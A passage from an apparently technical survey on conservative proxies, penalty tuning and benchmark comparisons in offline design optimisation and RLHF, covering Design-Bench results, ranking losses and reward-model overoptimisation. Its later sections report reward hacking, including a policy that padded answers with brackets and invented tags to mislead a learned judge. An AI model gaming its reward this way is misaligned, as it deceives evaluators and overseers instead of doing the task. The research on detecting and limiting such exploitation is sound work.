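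An offline stopping rule would remove some of this arbitrariness. In *Conservative Objective Models*, a 2020 workshop version of the method, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps and then returned the design with the highest minimum prediction across eight separate networks. Each network had eight layers, one with a different activation function from the rest, and the position of that layer varied between networks. When all the networks had the same architecture, their predictions kept rising along the search, so the rule usually picked the last step. With varied networks, it stopped close to the peak of the true objective. The rule also greatly improved the plain proxy's results, although they stayed below the conservative ones. A baseline should therefore get the same stopping rule as the method it is compared with.

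### Setting α through a constraint

The right α depends on the scale of the scores and on how strongly the proxy overrates unfamiliar designs, so a value that works for one problem may be useless for another. Trabucco and colleagues replace it with a limit on the score gap. Training minimises the regression loss ½ E[(g(x) − y)²] subject to

E_{x∼μ}[g(x)] − E_{x∼D}[g(x)] ≤ τ

where μ is again the distribution of endpoints of the ascent and D the distribution of measured designs. The program raises α while the gap exceeds τ and lowers it while the gap is smaller. Because the scores are standardised, τ has a direct meaning. With τ = 0.5, the endpoints may score on average at most half a standard deviation above the measured designs. The 2021 paper uses 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones.

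In the leg-length example, the constraint fixes the slope of the line. The next table expresses τ in standard deviations of the measured scores and keeps 50 ascent steps in training:

| τ | Slope of the proxy | True performance after 50 steps | True performance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.71 | −1.51 |
| No limit | 1.50 | 0.00 | −5.25 |

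A larger τ permits a larger gap, so it loosens the constraint and makes the result more sensitive to the length of the search. The 2021 paper reports that a larger τ made the search more stable on Hopper Controller and a DNA task, which is the opposite of what its constraint would suggest. That report also conflicts with the 2020 version, in which Trabucco and colleagues used τ = 0.05 for every task and found that performance on two of them fell when τ was too large. The two versions use the same inequality but train the proxy somewhat differently, so their values of τ are not interchangeable. The 2021 remark may be a slip, or a very tight constraint may have made training erratic, but a lower τ is still the more cautious choice.

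The tuning advice in *Design-Bench* needs the same care. The paper recommends setting τ or α as high as possible while the proxy still predicts held-out data well. For α, this gives as much caution as the fit allows, but for τ, the same caution requires the lowest value that still gives a good fit. Either way, the fit can show that a penalty is too strong but not that it is too weak, because plain regression with no penalty fits the data best.

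### Offline signals for choosing settings

An ordinary held-out sample contains the same kinds of designs as the training data, but the search is supposed to find better ones. Beckham and colleagues therefore train on designs that score below a threshold and validate on those above it, which tests whether a model can extrapolate towards better designs.

Beckham and colleagues propose five validation measures for diffusion models, which generate designs by removing noise step by step. One is the model's own loss on the better designs. Another is the average predicted score of its 128 best samples, which requires a second learned proxy, trained on both parts of the data. Optimised samples can exploit this second proxy too, especially if it was trained on little data. They suggest that it may be wiser to use measures that depend less on the size of the proxy's predictions, such as the distance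 between the generated designs and the better measured ones.

Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, measured how well two signals predict the quality of the final design. They trained five kinds of proxy, including a plain one and a conservative objective model, with eight random seeds each, and tested them on high-scoring designs excluded from training. One signal was the squared error on these designs. The other was the share of the proxy's top k designs that belong to the true top k, averaged over all k. A perfect ranking scores close to 1 on this second measure and a random one about 0.5.

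The table gives the rank correlation of each signal with the final score. A positive number means proxies that looked better on the signal also led to better designs. D'Kitty is another four-legged robot, and the goal of the two TF-Bind tasks is to find short DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein.

| Task | Squared error | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
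| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF-Bind-8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF-Bind-10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

The ranking measure did better than squared error on every task, by 0.36 on average. On TF-Bind-10, proxies with lower squared error tended to produce worse designs. But the ranking measure was still weak on three of the five tasks. Even if the 40 runs were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.31 to be distinguishable from chance, and the runs are not independent because they come from only five methods. The paper also gives two values for the ranking measure on D'Kitty, 0.64 in a plot and 0.50 in its table.

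These correlations compare different methods, so they are weak evidence about whether either signal is useful for choosing the penalty strength within one method. Squared error is especially problematic for this purpose because a conservative proxy is meant to underrate unfamiliar designs, so it will have a large error on good designs outside its training data.

The leg-length example shows how both signals can fail. Suppose the designer trains on lengths up to 0.4 and validates on lengths between 0.4 and 0.5. Validation squared error is lowest at α ≈ 0.002, because the plain line slightly overestimates the performance of the longer robots. After refitting on all the data with this α, a search of 50 steps ends at a length of 1.87 with a true performance of 0.24, far below the starting robot's 0.75. The ranking measure can't be used to choose α, because every line with a positive slope ranks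 the validation robots perfectly. The ranking is wrong only beyond a length of 1, where the designer has no robots.

### When learning to rank helps

A designer can also train the proxy to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. The reasoning is that any strictly increasing transformation of the true objective has the same best design, so exact scores are unnecessary. In the version that worked best for Tan and colleagues, each training example is a list of 1,000 measured designs. The loss turns the true scores y and the predictions g into two sets of probabilities and compares them:

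−Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(yⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(yᵢ) and qⱼ = exp(g(xⱼ))/Σᵢ exp(g(xᵢ))

A proxy trained with a ranking loss can make predictions on a very different scale from the standardised scores, which changes the proxy's slopes and therefore how far each step goes. Tan and colleagues standardise the trained proxy's predictions using their mean and standard deviation on the training data, so they can reuse the step size and number of steps from regression.

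Standardising predictions is also a useful check on conservative training. If it removes a conservative proxy's advantage, the penalty was mainly shortening the search. In the leg-length example it would remove the advantage completely, because standardising makes all lines with a positive slope identical.

Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with this ranking loss in nine existing methods on five tasks, and the score fell in only two of the 45 cases. For plain gradient ascent, the gains ranged from 1.7% to 4.3%, and on four of the five tasks they were smaller than the baseline's standard deviation between seeds. On Ant, plain gradient ascent with the ranking loss scored 0.280, while the paper's full ranking method scored 0.949. Both use the same loss and standardised predictions, so the gap must come from other choices, such as the search settings or how the training lists were built.

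*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, the 2026 paper whose theory named data mismatch as the main source of error, also analyses when ranking should beat regression. Its measure of failure is the probability that a proxy ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. For a proxy trained on pairs of designs, the paper bounds this probability by the sum of four terms: the ranking error in training, the complexity of the model, a sampling error that shrinks with more data, and the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. For regression, the bound is

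(8/γ²) × (training squared error + complexity and sampling terms)

where γ is the smallest difference in true value between a near-optimal design and a worse one. If γ = 0.5 and the squared error is 0.05, the first part alone comes to 1.6, which is no limit on a probability. The ranking bound is tighter when γ is small, the training ranking error is low and the mismatch is moderate.

This comparison is between two upper bounds, so it does not prove that ranking works better. Regression may perform well even if its bound is loose. If the objective varies continuously, designs just above and just below the near-optimal threshold have almost the same value, so γ is close to zero and the regression bound is uninformative. The regression bound also has no mismatch term, although regression is also less reliable on unfamiliar designs. When the near-optimal designs lie far from all the data, the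 mismatch makes the ranking bound uninformative as well. The theory also does not cover the search, and gradient ascent can still fail on a proxy with the right ranking if the proxy's slopes are irregular.

### Fixed strength, target divergence and early stopping

A fixed β has the same weakness as a fixed α, since its effect depends on the scale of the proxy. In the three-answer example, a KL penalty with β = 2.5 limits the exploit to 5% of answers. If a retrained reward model ranks the answers identically but doubles every score, the exploit rises to 73% under the same β.

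A *target divergence* avoids the dependence on scale. After each batch, the training program measures the policy's divergence from the reference policy, then raises β if the divergence is above the target and lowers β if it is below. A target of 0.15 holds the exploit at 5% in both versions of the example. But the developer still has to choose the target, and a good value depends on how far the reward model can be trusted. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic reward model tolerated a far larger divergence than the ordinary one.

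*Early stopping* uses no penalty. The developer saves the policy at regular intervals and keeps the last version within the chosen divergence. One run produces policies at many divergences, whereas each fixed β needs its own run. Early stopping is a serious baseline because Leo Gao and co-workers found that a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between divergence and true reward. If a penalised policy does not beat an unpenalised one saved at the same divergence, the penalty has only slowed training down.

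Some distance penalties come with guidance for tuning them offline. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula for λ, for example, requires no true rewards beyond people's ratings of the reference policy's existing answers. For CbAS, which weights samples from a generative model, Trabucco and colleagues recommend tracking the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. A thousand equally weighted samples have an effective size of 1,000. If one sample has half the total weight, the effective size drops to about 4, and the retrained model will depend almost entirely on a few designs.

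### A tuning procedure

This procedure for a design problem combines these results. It gives the plain baseline and the penalised method the same search budget, including the number of settings tried.

1. Before training, fix the maximum number of search steps, the starting designs, the number of final candidates and the number of settings that each method may try.
2. Standardise the design variables and the scores. For sequences, search over log-probabilities.
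3. Set aside the best-scoring designs, for example the top fifth, and train on the rest. Use the same network, training time and random seeds for both methods.
4. Find a step size, scaled by √d, at which the plain proxy's prediction rises at each step. Use it for both methods.
5. Spend the baseline's trials on its own settings, such as network size, regularisation and an ensemble minimum. Choose among them by how well the proxy ranks the designs set aside.
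6. Spend the same number of trials on the penalty. Try values of τ such as 0.05, 0.5 and 2, discard any that clearly worsen the ranking, and keep the smallest that remains. If the ranking cannot separate them, use the published default of 0.5 for continuous designs or 2.0 for discrete ones.
7. Retrain both proxies on all the data with the chosen settings. Run both searches for the same number of steps, and no further than the ascents used in conservative training. If an offline rule picks the stopping point, apply it to both.
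8. Repeat the penalised search with standardised predictions, to see how much of the benefit comes from shorter moves.
9. Submit the same number of candidates from each method, use the oracle only now, and report every setting tried along with the spread between seeds.

For a language model, a fair comparison uses the same reward model, number of updates and number of sampled answers for both methods. The unpenalised baseline gets as many runs as there are values of β, policies are saved throughout, and the two methods are compared at equal divergence.

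## What design benchmarks show about the gains

Few published comparisons meet every condition of a fair test, but together they show where conservative training helps a design search. Conservative objective models have the longest record, with comparisons from 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026 that draw most of their tasks from *Design-Bench*.

### How Design-Bench scores a method

The final version of the benchmark, which Trabucco and colleagues published in 2022, has eight tasks:

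| Task | What the search designs | Size of a design | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Body of a four-legged robot that runs fast | 60 numbers | Physics simulator |
| D'Kitty | Body of another four-legged robot that walks to a fixed point | 56 numbers | Physics simulator |
| Hopper Controller | Weights of a network that controls a hopping robot | 5,126 numbers | Physics simulator |
| Superconductor | Chemical formula with a high critical temperature | 86 numbers | Random forest |
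| TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10 | DNA sequence that binds strongly to a protein | 8 or 10 letters | Measured values for every sequence |
| NAS | Image-recognition network | 64 choices | Training and testing the network |
| ChEMBL | Molecule with a strong effect in one laboratory test | 31 symbols | Random forest |

Two of the oracles are themselves learned models. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, replaces laboratory work that would be too slow and expensive for a benchmark.

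For most tasks, the benchmark withholds the best designs in its collection and gives the methods the rest. For example, the Ant collection has 25,009 bodies, but the methods get only the 10,004 with the lowest scores. The benchmark scales scores so that the worst design in the whole collection gets 0 and the best gets 1. A design that scores above 1 is therefore better than every design in the collection, including the withheld ones.

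Each method proposes 128 designs, and the oracle scores them all. The main result is the best design's score, averaged over eight runs. Trabucco and colleagues argue that real projects similarly test a batch of designs and use the best one.

Some benchmark tasks are easier than they look. On TF-Bind-8, beating the best score in the training data is no evidence that a search method works, because the training data are the lower-scoring half of all possible sequences. The best score in the data, 0.439, is therefore roughly the median for all sequences. A random sequence beats it about half the time, and the best of 128 random sequences almost certainly does.

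### The 2021 and 2022 results

Conservative objective models averaged a score of 0.985 over seven tasks in the 2021 paper that introduced them. The next best method, gradient ascent on the mean of five plain proxies, averaged 0.852. The tasks were Ant, D'Kitty, Hopper Controller, Superconductor, TF-Bind-8, GFP and UTR. The final benchmark left out GFP, which involves fluorescent proteins, and UTR, which involves DNA sequences that affect protein production.

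The conservative model's entire lead over the ensemble comes from two tasks. It scored 0.499 higher on Ant and 0.470 higher on Hopper Controller, but 0.038 lower over the other five tasks combined.

Hopper Controller strongly affects the average because its scores can go far above 1, and the conservative model reached 2.056. Researchers later found a bug in the task's code and stopped using the task. Without Hopper Controller, the conservative model averages 0.807. The runner-up is then model inversion networks, a generative method that learns to produce designs for a requested score and averages about 0.80.

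The 2022 results from Trabucco and colleagues allow a direct comparison with gradient ascent on a single plain proxy:

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent | Conservative model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 | +1.021 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | +0.651 |
| ChEMBL | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 | +0.326 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | +0.075 |
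| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 | +0.073 |
| NAS | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 | +0.026 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 | −0.004 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 | −0.079 |

The gains on TF-Bind-10 and NAS are smaller than the conservative model's standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.14 on both tasks. On ChEMBL, an ensemble did as well as conservative training. Gradient ascent on the lowest prediction from five plain proxies scored 0.653, slightly more than the conservative model.

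### The comparison of 25 methods

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, with 25 methods on five of the eight tasks. It leaves out Hopper Controller, ChEMBL and NAS, as many recent papers do. The conservative model's mean rank is 10.3, against 12.0 for plain ascent and 11.6 for ascent on the minimum of five proxies. The paper's own new method ranks first, at 3.1.

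The scores on each task are more informative than the mean ranks:

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent | Minimum of five proxies | Conservative model | Rank of plain ascent | Rank of conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 0.916 | 22 | 9 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.884 | 0.949 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.460 | 3 | 17 |
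| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.953 | 6 | 9 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 9 | 10 |

Plain ascent ranks higher on three of the five tasks, but its mean rank is worse because it does very badly on the two robot tasks. If Ant were also left out, plain ascent would have the better mean rank, 9.5 against 10.6.

Based on the standard deviations over eight runs, the gap of 0.050 on Superconductor is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gaps on TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10 could easily be due to chance. The gaps on the two robots are more than ten times their standard errors.

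The conservative model fell from first place to the middle of the table for two reasons. First, the omitted tasks include two of its largest wins over plain ascent, Hopper Controller and ChEMBL. On the five remaining tasks, its mean rank was already 3.2 out of ten in 2022, against 5.0 for plain ascent. Second, it has more competition, with eight methods beating it on Ant in the 2026 table, compared with only one in 2022.

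### Where conservative training pays

These scores suggest that conservative training helps when plain ascent ends below the best design in the data, and slightly lowers scores otherwise. Plain ascent starts from the best measured designs, so it would match the best score in the data if it changed nothing. A lower final score means that the search has made good designs worse, which the penalty is meant to prevent. When ascent on the proxy finds better designs, the penalty mostly limits the improvement.

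Two further comparisons help to test this. Yao and colleagues included conservative objective models and plain ascent in their 2024 tests of the source critic, using a mostly different set of eight tasks. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) trained ten methods on only the lowest-scoring 1% of the data for six tasks. The next table counts how often the conservative model beat plain ascent in each comparison:

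| Comparison | Plain ascent below the data's best | Plain ascent above the data's best |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, eight tasks | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 2024, eight tasks | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 2026, five tasks | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 2026, 1% of the data, six tasks | none | 1 of 6 |

The conservative model won 10 of the 11 comparisons in which plain ascent fell below the data, but only 4 of the 16 in which it did not. These counts are not independent, because the comparisons share several tasks.

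The exception among the 11 is Branin, a standard test function of two variables. The best design in the data scored −13, plain ascent −115 and the conservative model −1,981. Conservative training can therefore make a failing search much worse, at least with the settings Yao and colleagues used.

In the other cases, the conservative model sometimes does considerably worse than plain ascent. On Superconductor, plain ascent improves on the best design in the data by 0.110 and the conservative model by only 0.060, so the penalty removes nearly half of the improvement. The losses were larger in the experiment with 1% of the data. The conservative model scored 0.438 on TF-Bind-8, against 0.782 for plain ascent, and 0.279 against 0.475 on one of three RNA design tasks. Its TF-Bind-8 score was the same to three decimals in all four runs and almost exactly matched the best score in the full training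 set, from which the searches took their starting designs. The conservative search probably returned a starting design unchanged.

Other regularised methods follow the same pattern in the 2026 table. Qian and colleagues put ten methods in this category, including conservative objective models. Eight of the ten beat plain ascent on Ant and seven beat it on D'Kitty, but only four did on TF-Bind-10, two on TF-Bind-8 and none on Superconductor.

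Some methods avoid most of this trade-off, preventing failure on Ant with almost no loss on Superconductor. The ranking method scores 0.920 on Ant and 0.509 on Superconductor. Bidirectional learning, which learns mappings in both directions between low-scoring and high-scoring designs, scores 0.963 and 0.508. Plain ascent scores 0.510 on Superconductor.

The pattern is more useful for explaining benchmark results than for choosing a method, because a designer must test some of the designs from plain ascent to learn whether they are worse than those in the data.

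### Regularised methods that rank below plain ascent

Three of the regularised methods described earlier have worse mean ranks than plain ascent, which averages 12.0. Invariant objective models, which make the proxy predict a mediocre score for unfamiliar designs, average 14.1. RoMA, which flattens the proxy's slopes, averages 20.1, and Yao and colleagues' source critic, combined with Bayesian optimisation, averages 21.1.

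The mean rank is misleading for invariant objective models. They beat plain ascent by 0.616 on Ant and 0.075 on D'Kitty, and lose by no more than 0.044 on the other three tasks. Their average score is 0.772, well above plain ascent's 0.650. They rank lower because ranks don't reflect the size of a difference. Where many methods have similar scores, scoring 0.02 lower can move a method down eight places.

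RoMA (0.582) and the source critic (0.535) also have lower average scores than plain ascent. RoMA scores 0.430 on Ant, which is better than plain ascent but still below the best design in the data. The source critic scores 0.038 on Ant, the lowest of all 25 methods, and is also last on Superconductor.

The source critic does much better in its own paper, where Yao and colleagues report the best mean rank of 16 methods, 3.0 with 128 proposals and 3.8 with a single proposal. The two papers share only two tasks, D'Kitty and TF-Bind-8, and the method's scores on these are similar across the papers. It scores 0.72 on D'Kitty in both, below the best design in the data, and 0.954 and 0.926 on TF-Bind-8. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of tasks. Yao and colleagues did not test Ant or Superconductor, and they included molecule design, protein fluorescence and drug dosing,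 where the method did well.

The critic probably did not cause the low D'Kitty score. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Bayesian optimisation without the critic also scored 0.72, while gradient ascent scored 0.87 without the critic and 0.90 with it. Ranking complete methods cannot separate the effect of a penalty from that of the search method used with it.

### Copied scores and differences between studies

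Qian and colleagues ran four of the 24 existing methods and took the other 20 methods' scores from an earlier paper. When two recent tables agree on conservative objective models, they may therefore contain results from the same experiment. Copying can also spread mistakes. In the 2022 results, model inversion networks have the same scores and standard deviations on Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty as gradient ascent on the mean of five proxies, which is almost certainly a copying error. The Ant score is 0.445 in those results and 0.906 in the 2026 table.

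When researchers do run a method again, the results can differ by much more than the reported spread:

| Method | Task | One study | Another study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of five proxies | Ant | 0.479 ± 0.064 (2022) | 0.282 ± 0.033 (2026) |
| RoMA | D'Kitty | 1.02 ± 0.04 (2024) | 0.767 ± 0.031 (2026) |
| Bidirectional learning | TF-Bind-8 | 0.735 ± 0.086 (2024) | 0.973 ± 0.000 (2026) |
| Conservative model | TF-Bind-10 | 0.730 ± 0.136 (2022) | 0.644 ± 0.052 (2026) |

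The standard deviations cover only differences between random seeds within one implementation, not changes in code, step size or network. Those changes shift scores here by up to 0.25, while most gaps between neighbouring methods in the 2026 table are below 0.02. RoMA has the best D'Kitty score in the 2024 comparison and one of the worst in the 2026 table.

Even the conservative model's large advantage on Ant may be partly due to search settings. With 1% of the data, plain ascent scored 0.734 on Ant, but only 0.273 with the full data. Removing 99% of the training data is unlikely to improve a proxy, so the low full-data score is probably due in large part to where the search started or to its 200 steps, four times as many as the conservative search takes. The conservative model still led with 1% of the data, scoring 0.908, but its lead was 0.174, compared with 0.643 on the full data.

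### The best of 128 and the typical proposal

Reporting only the best of 128 proposals favours methods with variable results. If each proposal independently has a 2% chance of reaching a target, at least one of the 128 will reach it in 92% of runs. A method whose proposals each succeed half the time will score hardly any better, although it is far more useful to someone who can build only one robot.

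The 2021 paper by Trabucco and colleagues also gives the median score of the 128 proposals. The next table sets it beside the best score:

| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent, best | Plain ascent, median | Conservative model, best | Conservative model, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.944 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.949 | 0.885 |
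| Hopper Controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 2.056 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.439 | 0.386 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.945 | 0.497 |

On D'Kitty, the conservative model beats plain ascent by 0.075 on the best proposal but by 0.376 on the median one. Plain ascent damages most of its designs, but the best-of-128 score doesn't reflect this because a few are undamaged. On Superconductor and TF-Bind-8, plain ascent scores higher than the conservative model, and its lead is slightly larger on the median proposal than on the best one.

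The conservative model's medians are also less impressive in absolute terms. Its typical proposal is worse than the best robot in the data on Ant and only matches the best on D'Kitty. The most extreme case is CMA-ES, an evolutionary search run on a plain proxy. It has the highest Ant score in the 2022 and 2026 tables, 1.214 and 1.712, but its median proposal in the 2021 paper scored −0.045, worse than the worst robot in the data.

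Yao and colleagues also tested the methods more strictly, with a single proposal each. Conservative objective models ranked second of the 16 methods by mean rank with one proposal, but tenth with 128. On D'Kitty, a single conservative design averaged 0.90, slightly above the best in the data, while a single design from plain ascent averaged 0.57. On TF-Bind-8, plain ascent's score fell from 0.977 with 128 proposals to 0.429 with one.

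The number of proposals also affects how useful the source critic appears, because a defence against bad candidates is worth more when the user can test only a few. With one proposal, adding the critic to Bayesian optimisation raised the average score on seven of the eight tasks, for example from −52.5 to 21.3 on the molecule-design task. With 128 proposals, the critic lowered the score on that task from 135.3 to 122.1, and most of the other changes were small.

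### Learned oracles

Superconductor is the only task in the 2026 table on which the conservative model does clearly worse than plain ascent, and the only one of the five with a learned oracle. The oracle, a random forest, ranks held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92 with their measured critical temperatures. But those materials are ordinary, whereas a search proposes unusual ones. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such oracles may not always be accurate, but they expect the forest to be more accurate than the proxies on new designs because it was trained on more data.

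A random forest also cannot detect some kinds of failure, because it averages scores from its training data and so gives even an absurd formula a score within the range of real materials. Plain ascent can produce such formulas because it does not restrict the 86 numbers to materials that could exist. In a simulator, a badly designed robot can fall over, but the forest has no equivalent test. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether plain ascent is finding better superconductors or exploiting errors that the proxy and the forest share, so the conservative model's lower score on this task is weak evidence against it.

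Learned oracles affect the earlier results too. In the 2021 comparison, three of the seven tasks had learned oracles, including the fluorescence and protein-production tasks, which used neural networks. On the fluorescence task, plain ascent, its two ensemble versions and the conservative model all scored 0.864.

With 1% of the data, the conservative model scored far below plain gradient ascent on TF-Bind-8, where the oracle has a measured value for every sequence. The losses therefore do not depend on a learned oracle.

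### Stability along the search path

SOO-Bench, a set of benchmarks that Hong Qian and co-workers presented in 2025, evaluates how stable a search is along its path. A final score does not show how long the search would have stayed good.

The leg-length example shows why this can change a comparison. One simple measure of stability is the number of steps at which the current design beats the starting robot. In a 200-step search with η = 0.02, that number is 33 for plain ascent and 97 for the conservative proxy with α = 0.04. Plain ascent would score higher in a benchmark that evaluated only the design at step 17, but the conservative proxy would score higher at step 50.

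Conservative objective models had the same stability advantage in the 2021 experiments. However, a search that never leaves its starting design is also perfectly stable, and this appears to have happened with the conservative model on TF-Bind-8 with 1% of the data. A stability score is therefore useful only alongside the improvement over the starting design.

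## What language-model and offline reinforcement learning comparisons show

A distance penalty may help by producing a better policy at a given distance from the reference policy, or it may only stop the policy from moving further, which a developer could do with less compute by ending the run early. The same question arose in design searches, where part of the conservative model's advantage came from taking fewer steps.

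### The gold-model experiments of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

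Two simple curves fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they are

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of about 6. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, it peaks at 1.48, but only at a KL divergence of 55. Gao and colleagues found the same kind of difference: reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence and reached a higher peak. They chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

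Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold scores began to fall later in optimisation. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy's score, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extrapolation.

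"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of the penalty coefficient β. At any given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one but no measurably higher gold scores. Each penalised run settled at a point on the unpenalised run's curve of gold score against KL divergence, so the penalty's effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping".

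The result has several limits. Gao and colleagues warn that it may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they tested the penalty with only one size of policy and proxy. PPO also restricts how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even the unpenalised run was constrained. The gold model and the proxies came from the same GPT-3 family and may share errors. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning use KL divergence so differently that comparing policies at equal KL is fair only within one optimisation method.

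Gao and colleagues also use the fitted curve to calculate that collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model k times along the way would raise the final gold score at a given distance d by b d log k. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round, but did not test this.

### Later evidence on early stopping

Lambert writes in his textbook that a stronger KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. But Gao and colleagues found no such reduction in their experiment.

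Other kinds of regularisation do change the trade-off. Dai and colleagues compared their support constraint, which rules out tokens absent from the reward model's training data, with KL penalties of several strengths. With the KL penalties, the gold score started to fall at shorter distances, while the support constraint avoided over-optimisation even at larger ones.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found another exception when they kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way got better gold scores than any fixed β gave, including at comparable KL divergences from the initial policy.

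The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty does not predict the gain from resets. If each stage runs to its optimum, i stages multiply an answer's reference probability by exp(g/β) i times, which is the same as one stage with β/i. A weaker fixed penalty should then do as well, but it did not. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path the policy takes during training. Late in each stage, the policy settled into a region where small changes to its weights hardly affected the proxy's score, and there the reward model also predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately. But resets need many more training steps, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

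They then aimed for such flat regions directly by maximising

J(φ) − γ ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where J(φ) is the average proxy score of a policy with weights φ, and γ sets the strength of the second term. The reasoning is that an exploit often depends on odd details of an answer, so its high score disappears after a small change. This *gradient regularisation* contains no distance from the reference policy. It made each weight update take 150 milliseconds instead of 60 in one set-up, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the added cost was small.

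The next table gives win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing RLHF methods. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
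| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early, based on the win rate on the training prompts. If a KL penalty only stopped the policy sooner, the unpenalised runs should have matched the penalised ones. They fell short at every model size, by 8.6 percentage points for the largest. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the strength of each regularised method was tuned and the unpenalised baseline had no strength to tune. Even so, the gap is evidence that the 2022 result does not hold for every training set-up.

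### Learned judges and rule-checked rewards

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason, but mostly in tasks where a rule can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used method of this kind, explains that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The method uses a rule-based reward, 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, because reward models can be exploited. Its argument for removing the penalty therefore does not extend to learned proxies.

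Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on the GSM8K mathematics problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters saw the correct answer and rated each solution's correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on the test problems for policies of two sizes:

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Learned judge, 0.5 billion | Learned judge, 1.5 billion |
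|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the learned judge, the larger policy ended far below its starting score when trained without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw the smaller policy fill its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags, which misled the judge even though the judge had the correct answer.

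Other results with rule-checked rewards are mixed. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports only small changes after removing the penalty from the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In *APO* (2025), a vision-language model learned to reason faster and better without the penalty but did worse on general benchmarks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training without a penalty easily collapsed, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. Such a weak penalty can hardly keep a policy close to its reference, so it probably helped by stabilising training.

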